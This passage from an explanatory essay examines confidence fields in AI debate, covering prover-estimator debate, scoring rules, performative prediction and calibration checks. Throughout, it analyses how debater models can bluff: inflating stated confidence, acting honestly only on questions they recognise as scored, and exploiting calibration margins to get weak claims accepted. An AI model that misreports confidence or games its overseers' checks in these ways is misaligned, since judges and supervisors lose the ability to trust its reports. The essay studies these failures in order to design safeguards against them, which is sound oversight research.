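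A confidence field should therefore show numbers where the judge will read them. Words can accompany the numbers, but they add little and can distort them. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that readers understate the probabilities behind strong terms and overstate those behind weak ones. With words alone, a solid claim and a shaky one would look more alike than the debater intended. Numbers also let a supervisor score each claim later. All of these experiments tested people, and a model judge might respond differently. It would at least see any scale in its instructions without clicking a link.

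### Keeping probability apart from the quality of the evidence

A probability does not show how much evidence supports it. A debater might give the fever claim 50 per cent because doctors know that half of such fevers come from drug reactions, or because it has no information about the fever. Further evidence would probably change the second estimate more than the first. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge.

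Both institutions therefore treat confidence as separate from probability. In ICD 203, likelihood refers to the event, and confidence refers to the basis for the judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources. The IPCC guidance uses one scale for evidence (limited, medium or robust) and another for agreement (low, medium or high), and combines the two ratings into one of five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". Under the guidance, these levels are not probabilities.

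Readers can easily confuse the two. ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level in the same sentence as a likelihood. A research paper from the National Intelligence University (NIU) reports that questions from senior officials had revealed confusion about such sentences. A field with separate columns for probability and its basis keeps them apart. It could also borrow the IPCC's labels, so that the detergent claim would read "95%" in one column and "limited evidence: family's account only" in the other. A judge who saw both would have reason to question the 95%.

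### Who supplies the figures

The debater can write its own confidence figures. This works with any model and lets the debater use all the information it has, but it lets the debater bluff. Even if the debater doesn't bluff, its figures can be less informative than the probabilities it assigns to the words of its answers, as Bani-Harouni and colleagues found with their model before training it.

The confidence field could also use those word probabilities. The probability of a whole sentence would be a poor measure, because it also depends on how many other ways there are to phrase the claim. A better measure is the probability the model gives to "yes" when asked whether the claim is true. Outside supervisors may not have access to that probability, but they could ask the question ten times and count the "yes" answers. Both methods make deliberate overstatement harder, but a model whose probabilities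 have shifted toward the side it is arguing would still score its claims too high.

A third option is to ask another model for the confidence estimate. That model has no incentive to favor either side if its reward does not depend on who wins. If a model's confidence mainly reflects how hard a question is for models in general, asking a different model would also lose little of what the debater knows about its own reliability. However, a weaker model may not understand the claims, and any model would need the same documents as the debaters.

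*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) suggests combining these approaches in future experiments but does not report a test. Both debaters would go through an argument step by step and answer whether each claim seems true, and the experimenter would compare the probabilities they assign to their answers. In the rash debate, if those probabilities differed widely on the detergent claim, the judge would know to examine it.

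### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' main proposal goes further by having one side, the estimator, give all the probabilities. The other side, the prover, answers a question and breaks its case into smaller claims, and the estimator states how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks a claim, says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks that claim down in the next round. In the last round, a human judges one small claim directly.

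The reward encourages accurate estimates. Suppose the estimator gives the last claim a probability p and the prover says p is too high. The prover gains p if the claim is false and loses 1 − p if it is true, and the estimator gets the opposite. If the estimator says 90 per cent and the real chance is 60 per cent, the prover gains 0.4 × 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30 on average, which equals the estimator's error. If 90 per cent is correct, the prover gains nothing on average. Earlier rounds work similarly, but they compare the estimator's probability for a claim with its probabilities for the claim's parts.

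This design addresses the problem of obfuscated arguments, which appeared earlier in the debate about the two pipes. Suppose a number is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly test that it has factors, but neither can find them. A dishonest prover claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges, and claims that each range contains none. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. In an ordinary recursive debate, the opponent has to pick the false claim and can only guess. The estimator can instead give each claim a 90 per cent chance of being true. The prover cannot exploit these estimates because it doesn't know which range contains the factor either.

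The estimator reports a probability for every combination of true and false claims, so its output can also show that exactly one of the ten is false. The confidence field for the rash debate cannot express this. A judge who multiplied ten separate figures of 90 per cent would conclude that the number had a 35 per cent chance of being prime, although both debaters knew it was not. The field therefore needs a place to note claims that are either all true or all false, or that cannot all be true.

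An honest prover can guarantee itself a certain average reward against any estimator if it can answer every smaller claim correctly and find a stable way to break down the question. A breakdown is stable if small errors in the claims cause only limited errors in the conclusion. If each claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρε chance of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number.

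In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example, the question is whether most studies find that a drug works, and two-thirds of them do. Here ρ is 4, so a 5 per cent chance of error in each study gives at most a 20 per cent chance of error in the conclusion. An argument that needs all ten of its claims has a ρ of 10, so the same chance of error in each claim could make its conclusion wrong up to half the time.

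The other part of the guarantee, which protects against dishonest provers, does not need stability. For any prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average reward roughly in proportion to how often its answers are right. A prover that is right 70 per cent of the time can earn little more than 70 per cent of what an honest one can earn. The protocol rejects sound but unstable arguments because it cannot distinguish them from false ones.

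The result does not yet provide a practical training method. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but its construction uses the true answers, which nobody would have in practice. The bound on the estimator's size contains a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of claims per round, which is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. The result also holds only on average over many questions, and assumes that human judgement in the last round is correct. The definition of stability in an earlier version caused an error in the main theorem, which three new co-authors found and fixed.

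A confidence field added to ordinary debate has none of these guarantees. The debater rates its own claims, and the judge has to decide how much weight to give the numbers. In prover-estimator debate, the opponent supplies the numbers, and they determine the rewards directly, so no judge has to interpret them. A designer could add a column for the opponent's estimates to ordinary debate, but without prover-estimator debate's rewards, the opponent would tend to set them too low.

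### When an exact number looks too reliable

Many organisations prefer words to numbers because a number can suggest more precision than the evidence supports. *Imprecise Uncertain Reasoning* observes that practically all human probability judgements are imprecise. Models' figures can also be much less accurate than their precision suggests, as GPT-5.6 Sol's were in Sánchez's tests. The experiments on bracketed ranges do not settle this concern, because they measured whether readers understood the writer, and readers can understand an overconfident figure and still be misled by it.

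Small errors in confidence figures also compound when a judge combines them. If a conclusion needs ten independent claims to be true, it has about a 35 per cent chance of being right when each claim is 90 per cent likely, 60 per cent when each is 95 per cent likely, and 90 per cent when each is 99 per cent likely. Few debaters could reliably tell these cases apart. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require stability for a similar reason, arguing that people should distrust conclusions that depend very precisely on many imprecise claims.

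Rounding a confidence figure shows that it is imprecise and loses little accuracy. Rounding to the nearest 10 per cent moves a figure by at most 5 points, which lowers the expected reward under the squared scoring rule by at most 0.05², or 0.0025. Rounding needs more care near the ends of the scale, because changing 96 to 100 would remove a small but real doubt. ICD 203's scale stops at 1 and 99 per cent, and a confidence field could do the same. The field could also show the debater's record beside the figure, such as "95% (right 80% of the time at this level)", if the supervisor has graded answers to similar questions.

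The IPCC guidance matches the precision of a statement to the evidence. Authors who know only the direction of a change should state it and their confidence in it. They can give a range if the evidence supports one, and should give a single probability only when their confidence in it is high or very high. By that standard, the debater in the rash example should not have attached 95 per cent to the family's unsupported memory. The field could let the debater enter "70–95%" instead, or leave the probability blank and explain why. The judge would then need an instruction to give blank entries little weight, since a debater could otherwise leave the probability blank for every claim it doubted.

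## Can a confidence field be protected against bluffing?

A confidence field can be protected against bluffing only if debaters face a penalty for overstating their confidence. Supervisors can impose that penalty by scoring the stated figures against the truth. This works well if they can find the true answers to some questions and the debater can't tell which ones. The remaining safeguards are much weaker for questions that nobody can check.

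The obvious objection to a confidence field is that debaters can inflate a number as easily as a tone. Lin and Hooi told their cooperative debaters that the written score "represents the likelihood of your answer being accurate", and no model gained by ignoring the instruction. A debater rewarded for winning does gain by overstating its confidence, so the cheap-talk argument implies that the judge would eventually learn nothing from the field.

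### What a scoring rule adds

Under a proper scoring rule, a debater rewarded only for its score does best by reporting its actual confidence. In a debate, it is also rewarded for winning, and the judge sees the reported confidence before deciding, so the debater may gain by overstating it. A simple model illustrates this effect.

Suppose a debater believes that a claim has probability p of being true and reports r. Winning is worth w, and each unit of r raises the chance of winning by k. If k is 0.4, raising the figure from 50 to 60 per cent adds 4 points to the chance of winning. Once the truth is known, the debater pays L(1 − r)² if the claim is true and Lr² if it is false. Leaving out terms that don't depend on r, its average payoff is

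wkr − L(r − p)².

The gain from inflation grows steadily, but the penalty is tiny while r stays close to p, so a little inflation always pays. The best report is where the two balance:

r = p + wk/(2L),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With w = 1, k = 0.4 and L = 1, the debater adds 20 points. If it is 60 per cent sure, it reports 80, which adds 0.08 to its expected reward for winning and 0.04 to its expected penalty. If it is 80 per cent sure or more, it reports 100. Raising L to 10 cuts the inflation to 2 points. The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody seems to have measured k for a confidence field in adversarial debate.

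*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) analysed the general problem of an expert who is paid for accuracy but also benefits from the decision. In its example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster about rain before choosing between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony, and the forecaster is related to the hall's owner. An ordinary scoring rule cannot guarantee an honest forecast here.

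The mayor switches to the hall when the forecast passes some threshold, and a judge may treat claims the same way. Suppose the judge accepts any claim rated at 50 per cent or more, and acceptance is worth 1 to the debater. A debater whose true confidence p is below 0.5 will report 50 per cent whenever L(0.5 − p)² is less than 1. With L = 10, that covers every claim it thinks is at least 18 per cent likely to be true. Even with L = 100, it will still overstate its confidence by up to 10 points. A large penalty therefore works less well when the judge reacts sharply to small differences. But Boutilier points out that the incentive to misreport is greatest near the decision-maker's threshold, where a wrong choice does the decision-maker little harm.

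Large penalties also discourage honest debaters from listing doubtful claims. Even an honest report carries an average penalty of Lp(1 − p). With L = 10, a debater that is 95 per cent sure of a claim expects to lose 0.475, nearly half the value of winning, so it may prefer to leave the claim out. A fixed bonus of L/4 for each listed claim would solve this, because an honest debater would gain L(p − 0.5)² on average, which is never negative. But a debater could then gain L/4 for every trivial claim it was certain of. The rules would have to limit the number of claims or let someone else choose them.

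### When a judge can undo the inflation

If every debater adds 20 points to its stated confidence and the judge knows this, the judge can subtract them and read 80 per cent as 60. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) shows that inflated reports can reveal the whole truth to a sophisticated reader if the scale has no upper limit, but a credulous reader takes the same reports at face value and is deceived.

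Discounting stated confidence to correct for bluffing penalises honest debaters. If a debater truthfully reports 60 per cent, a judge that expects inflation will read it as 40. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) describes the same problem. People exaggerate at a cost to themselves, although nobody is systematically deceived, because the truth would make them look worse than they are.

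Subtraction also fails if debaters have different incentives. In the model above, a debater trained with L = 1 reports 80 when it is 60 per cent sure, and one trained with L = 10 reports 80 when it is 78 per cent sure. The judge can't interpret a report of 80 without knowing how the debater was trained.

Subtraction also cannot separate figures that have all reached 100 per cent. Kartik found that some bunching at the top of the scale persists however large the penalty for lying is, as long as it is finite. A logarithmic penalty avoids this because it is unlimited for a false claim stated at 100 per cent. The best report then satisfies r − p = (wk/L)r(1 − r). The last column below uses L = 0.5, which makes the penalty for small misreports near 50 per cent about the same as under the squared rule with L = 1.

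| Real confidence | Report, squared penalty, L = 1 | Report, squared penalty, L = 10 | Report, logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 32% | 50% |
| 60% | 80% | 62% | 75% |
| 80% | 100% | 82% | 88% |
| 90% | 100% | 92% | 94% |
| 95% | 100% | 97% | 97% |

The logarithmic reports remain distinct, so a judge that knew the debater's incentives could still work out the debater's real confidence. In practice, a designer would probably cap reports at 99 per cent to avoid unlimited penalties. Only debaters that were more than about 98 per cent sure would then all report the same figure, 99 per cent.

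### Scoring only the questions that someone can check

Supervisors will usually have true answers for only some of the questions, but they can mix those questions into training and score the field on them. If they score a share s of debates, and the debater can't tell which, inflation becomes wk/(2sL). With L = 10 and one debate in ten scored, inflation is back to 20 points. Raising L to 100 would bring it back to 2 points, but the penalty for a single false claim could then be up to 100 times the value of a win, which might make training erratic.

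The larger danger is that the debater learns to recognise the questions with known answers. It could then report almost honestly on those and claim 100 per cent on all the others. With L = 10, if it were 60 per cent sure of a claim, it would report 62 per cent in the scored debates and 100 per cent in the others, where the judge most needs help. The supervisor would see only the scored debates, and the record there would be excellent. The debater doesn't even have to be certain that a debate is unscored. If it thinks the chance of being scored is only one in 100, its best report is 100 per cent for any claim.

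Supervisors can make this harder by drawing the scored questions from the same source as the others. They could pay experts to investigate a few questions in depth, chosen at random, or use forecasts that can be checked against later events. Neither method helps with questions that no expert can answer and no later event will resolve.

Peer prediction methods score a report by comparing it with other people's reports when the truth is unavailable. But *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) reports no known method of this kind that handles incentives from outside the scoring system, such as a reward for winning a debate. Comparing two copies of one model could also reward them for sharing a misconception.

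### Why the verdict cannot replace the truth

Confidence can be scored against the verdict in every debate, but the judge reads the confidence figure before reaching that verdict, so the debater can influence the result it is predicting. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes predictions don't affect outcomes.

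Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study what happens when the assumption fails and a prediction influences the outcome. They call a prediction honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after accounting for that influence. Suppose a debater that reports confidence r has a 0.36 + 0.4r probability of winning. If it reports 60 per cent, it wins 60 per cent of the time, so 60 per cent is the honest report.

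Under the squared penalty, however, the debater does better by reporting 80 per cent. It then wins 68 per cent of the time, and its average penalty falls from 0.240 to 0.232, because a more one-sided outcome is easier to predict. If its honest figure were 40 per cent, it would do best to report 20 per cent, and it would then win only 32 per cent of the time. A debater rewarded only for predicting the verdict may therefore understate its confidence, even though this makes it more likely to lose.

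A reward for winning makes the inflation worse, and a heavier penalty can't remove it. If winning is worth 1, the debater with an honest figure of 60 per cent reports 100 per cent when the penalty weight L is 1 and 90 per cent when L is 10. It never reports less than 80 per cent, however large L becomes. A debater that was 60 per cent sure and scored against the truth would report 62 per cent when L is 10.

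Oesterheld and colleagues found that such distortions are typical. For predictions with two outcomes, scoring rules can bring the best report as close to honesty as desired, but these rules reward accuracy vastly more at some probabilities than at others. They compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the gap between the best report and an honest one arbitrarily small.

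Other remedies change the set-up. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to the model and describes a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) has two predictors compete on accuracy, so that one's gain is the other's loss, and proves that this removes their incentive to influence which action a decision-maker takes. But debaters also compete to win, which gives them a separate reason to influence the verdict.

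Oesterheld and colleagues also discuss training methods that hold the outcome fixed while the forecaster adjusts its report, then update the outcome and repeat. In the example, a report of 80 per cent leads to a win rate of 68 per cent, a report of 68 per cent leads to a win rate of about 63 per cent, and the reports settle at 60 per cent. Such training would make the debater an honest forecaster of the verdict, but the verdict can still be wrong.

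Counting only confident verdicts may not help either. In Liu and colleagues' detective debates, the most confident participants were right less than half the time. There was also weak evidence that more confident participants were more likely to choose the manipulated side.

A judge's prior beliefs can affect the verdict too. In one of Carro and colleagues' set-ups, model judges had to decide using only an assigned belief and the debate. A debater scored against those verdicts would have reason to predict the judges' beliefs as well as the strength of its own case.

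### Hiding the field from some judges

Another way to reduce inflation is to show the judge the field in only a random share of debates. If that share is d and the debater doesn't know which debates it covers, inflation falls to dwk/(2L). With L = 1 and the field visible in a quarter of debates, a debater that is 60 per cent sure reports 65 instead of 80. But in the other three-quarters, the judge gets no help from the field. Boutilier found more generally that a decision-maker who conceals or randomises the response to a forecast can reduce misreporting but not eliminate it.

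Boutilier also proves that honest reporting is again the expert's best strategy if the decision-maker deducts from the expert's score whatever the expert gains from the decision. In a debate, the designer needs to deduct only the part of the reward for winning that comes from the confidence field. Deducting the whole reward would leave a debater no reason to argue well.

With model judges, the designer could do this by running two copies of the judge. One copy would read the flattened debate without the field, and its verdict would determine the debater's reward for winning. The other would read the debate with the field, and the supervisor would act on its verdict. The field would then have no effect on the reward for winning, so k would be zero and honest reporting would be the debater's best strategy even if the supervisor scored few claims. The supervisor would still need to score some,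 because otherwise the debater would have no reason to report accurately.

Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement, and it assumes that the debater cares only about its training reward. A debater that wanted a particular real-world verdict for reasons other than reward could still gain by bluffing, and the designer might not know how much it could gain. Boutilier derives limits on how far an expert would misreport when its interests are only roughly known. Under smooth scoring rules such as the squared rule, cutting the uncertainty about those interests to a quarter only halves the largest possible misreport.

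### Correcting figures by the debater's record

A judge that knows a debater's track record can correct its stated confidence without knowing its incentives, much as Zhang and colleagues did using results on similar tasks. This can remove consistent overstatement, but not the bunching of reports at 100 per cent.

A well-calibrated record doesn't guarantee honest reporting. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) describes a place where each day's weather matches the previous day's 80 per cent of the time. An honest forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance of rain after a wet day and 20 per cent after a dry one. Over the paper's ten sample days, that forecaster passes a calibration test, but so does one whose forecasts are all 60 or 40 per cent. One whose forecasts are all 100 or 0 per cent fails. The paper also cites a result by Foster and Vohra that even someone who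 knows nothing about how the weather behaves can produce calibrated forecasts.

A debater could use such vagueness to get weak claims accepted. Suppose a judge accepts any claim rated at 70 per cent or more. The debater makes 100 claims, half of them 90 per cent likely to be true and half 50 per cent likely. If it reports honestly, the judge accepts 50 claims, of which about 5 are false. If it reports 70 per cent for all of them, the judge accepts 100, of which about 30 are false. The debater's calibration is still perfect, because 70 of the 100 claims are true. It has understated its confidence in the strong claims so that it can overstate its confidence in the weak ones. A squared penalty would rise from an average of 0.17 to 0.21 per claim, but the debater might accept the higher penalty to win.

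A record can also mislead if most of it comes from unimportant claims. Suppose a debater states 80 per cent for 90 trivial claims, all of them true, and for 10 decisive claims, half of them true. Overall, 95 of the 100 claims were right, so the judge treats its next 80 per cent as 95 per cent, even if that claim is a decisive one with only an even chance of being true. Understating confidence in trivial claims is worthwhile only if the debater benefits across many debates. Supervisors could guard against it by keeping a separate record for disputed claims.

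If the calibration test tolerates some error, a debater can use that margin to be more persuasive. *Persuasive Calibration* (2025) finds that the most persuasive predictor within such a margin overstates its high probabilities and understates its low ones. A check of average confidence could miss these errors because they may cancel out, so supervisors should compare stated confidence with results at each level.

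### Letting the opponent challenge a number

An opponent may know more than the supervisor about whether a debater's stated confidence is too high, so a confidence field could use the bet from prover-estimator debate. The opponent would bet that the stated confidence is too high or too low. If it chose the right direction, it would win from the debater, on average, an amount equal to the error. The bet discourages understating confidence as well as bluffing.

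This can deter even small bluffs. If the designer multiplies the bet by c and the opponent knows the real probability, the debater loses c|r − p| on average. When c is greater than wk, this loss exceeds the gain from any inflation. Under the squared penalty, the debater always gained on balance by inflating a little.

The weakness is that the opponent may be mistaken. If the real probability is 60 per cent but the opponent believes it is 70, the debater can report just under 70 and tempt the opponent into calling it too low. If the opponent believes it is 50, the debater can gain by reporting just over 50. A debater that can guess its opponent's estimate does best to report a number close to it, so the field reflects the opponent's knowledge more than the debater's.

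Someone also has to settle the bet. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe how debaters might narrow a dispute about a large change to a computer program until a person can resolve it. One debater says a function returns the wrong value, and the argument moves to a single step, then to a library the step uses, and finally to which version of the library is installed. A judge can check the version without understanding the whole program. In the rash debate, an argument about the detergent might come down to the date on a receipt.

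The solver's reply helped Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge, and it also made the model trained with that judge nearly as accurate as one trained with the ordinary judge and no reply. That experiment tested arguments, though, not confidence figures. But if the debaters can't reduce a disputed claim to something checkable, only the judge's opinion can settle the bet, and both sides again gain by persuading the judge.
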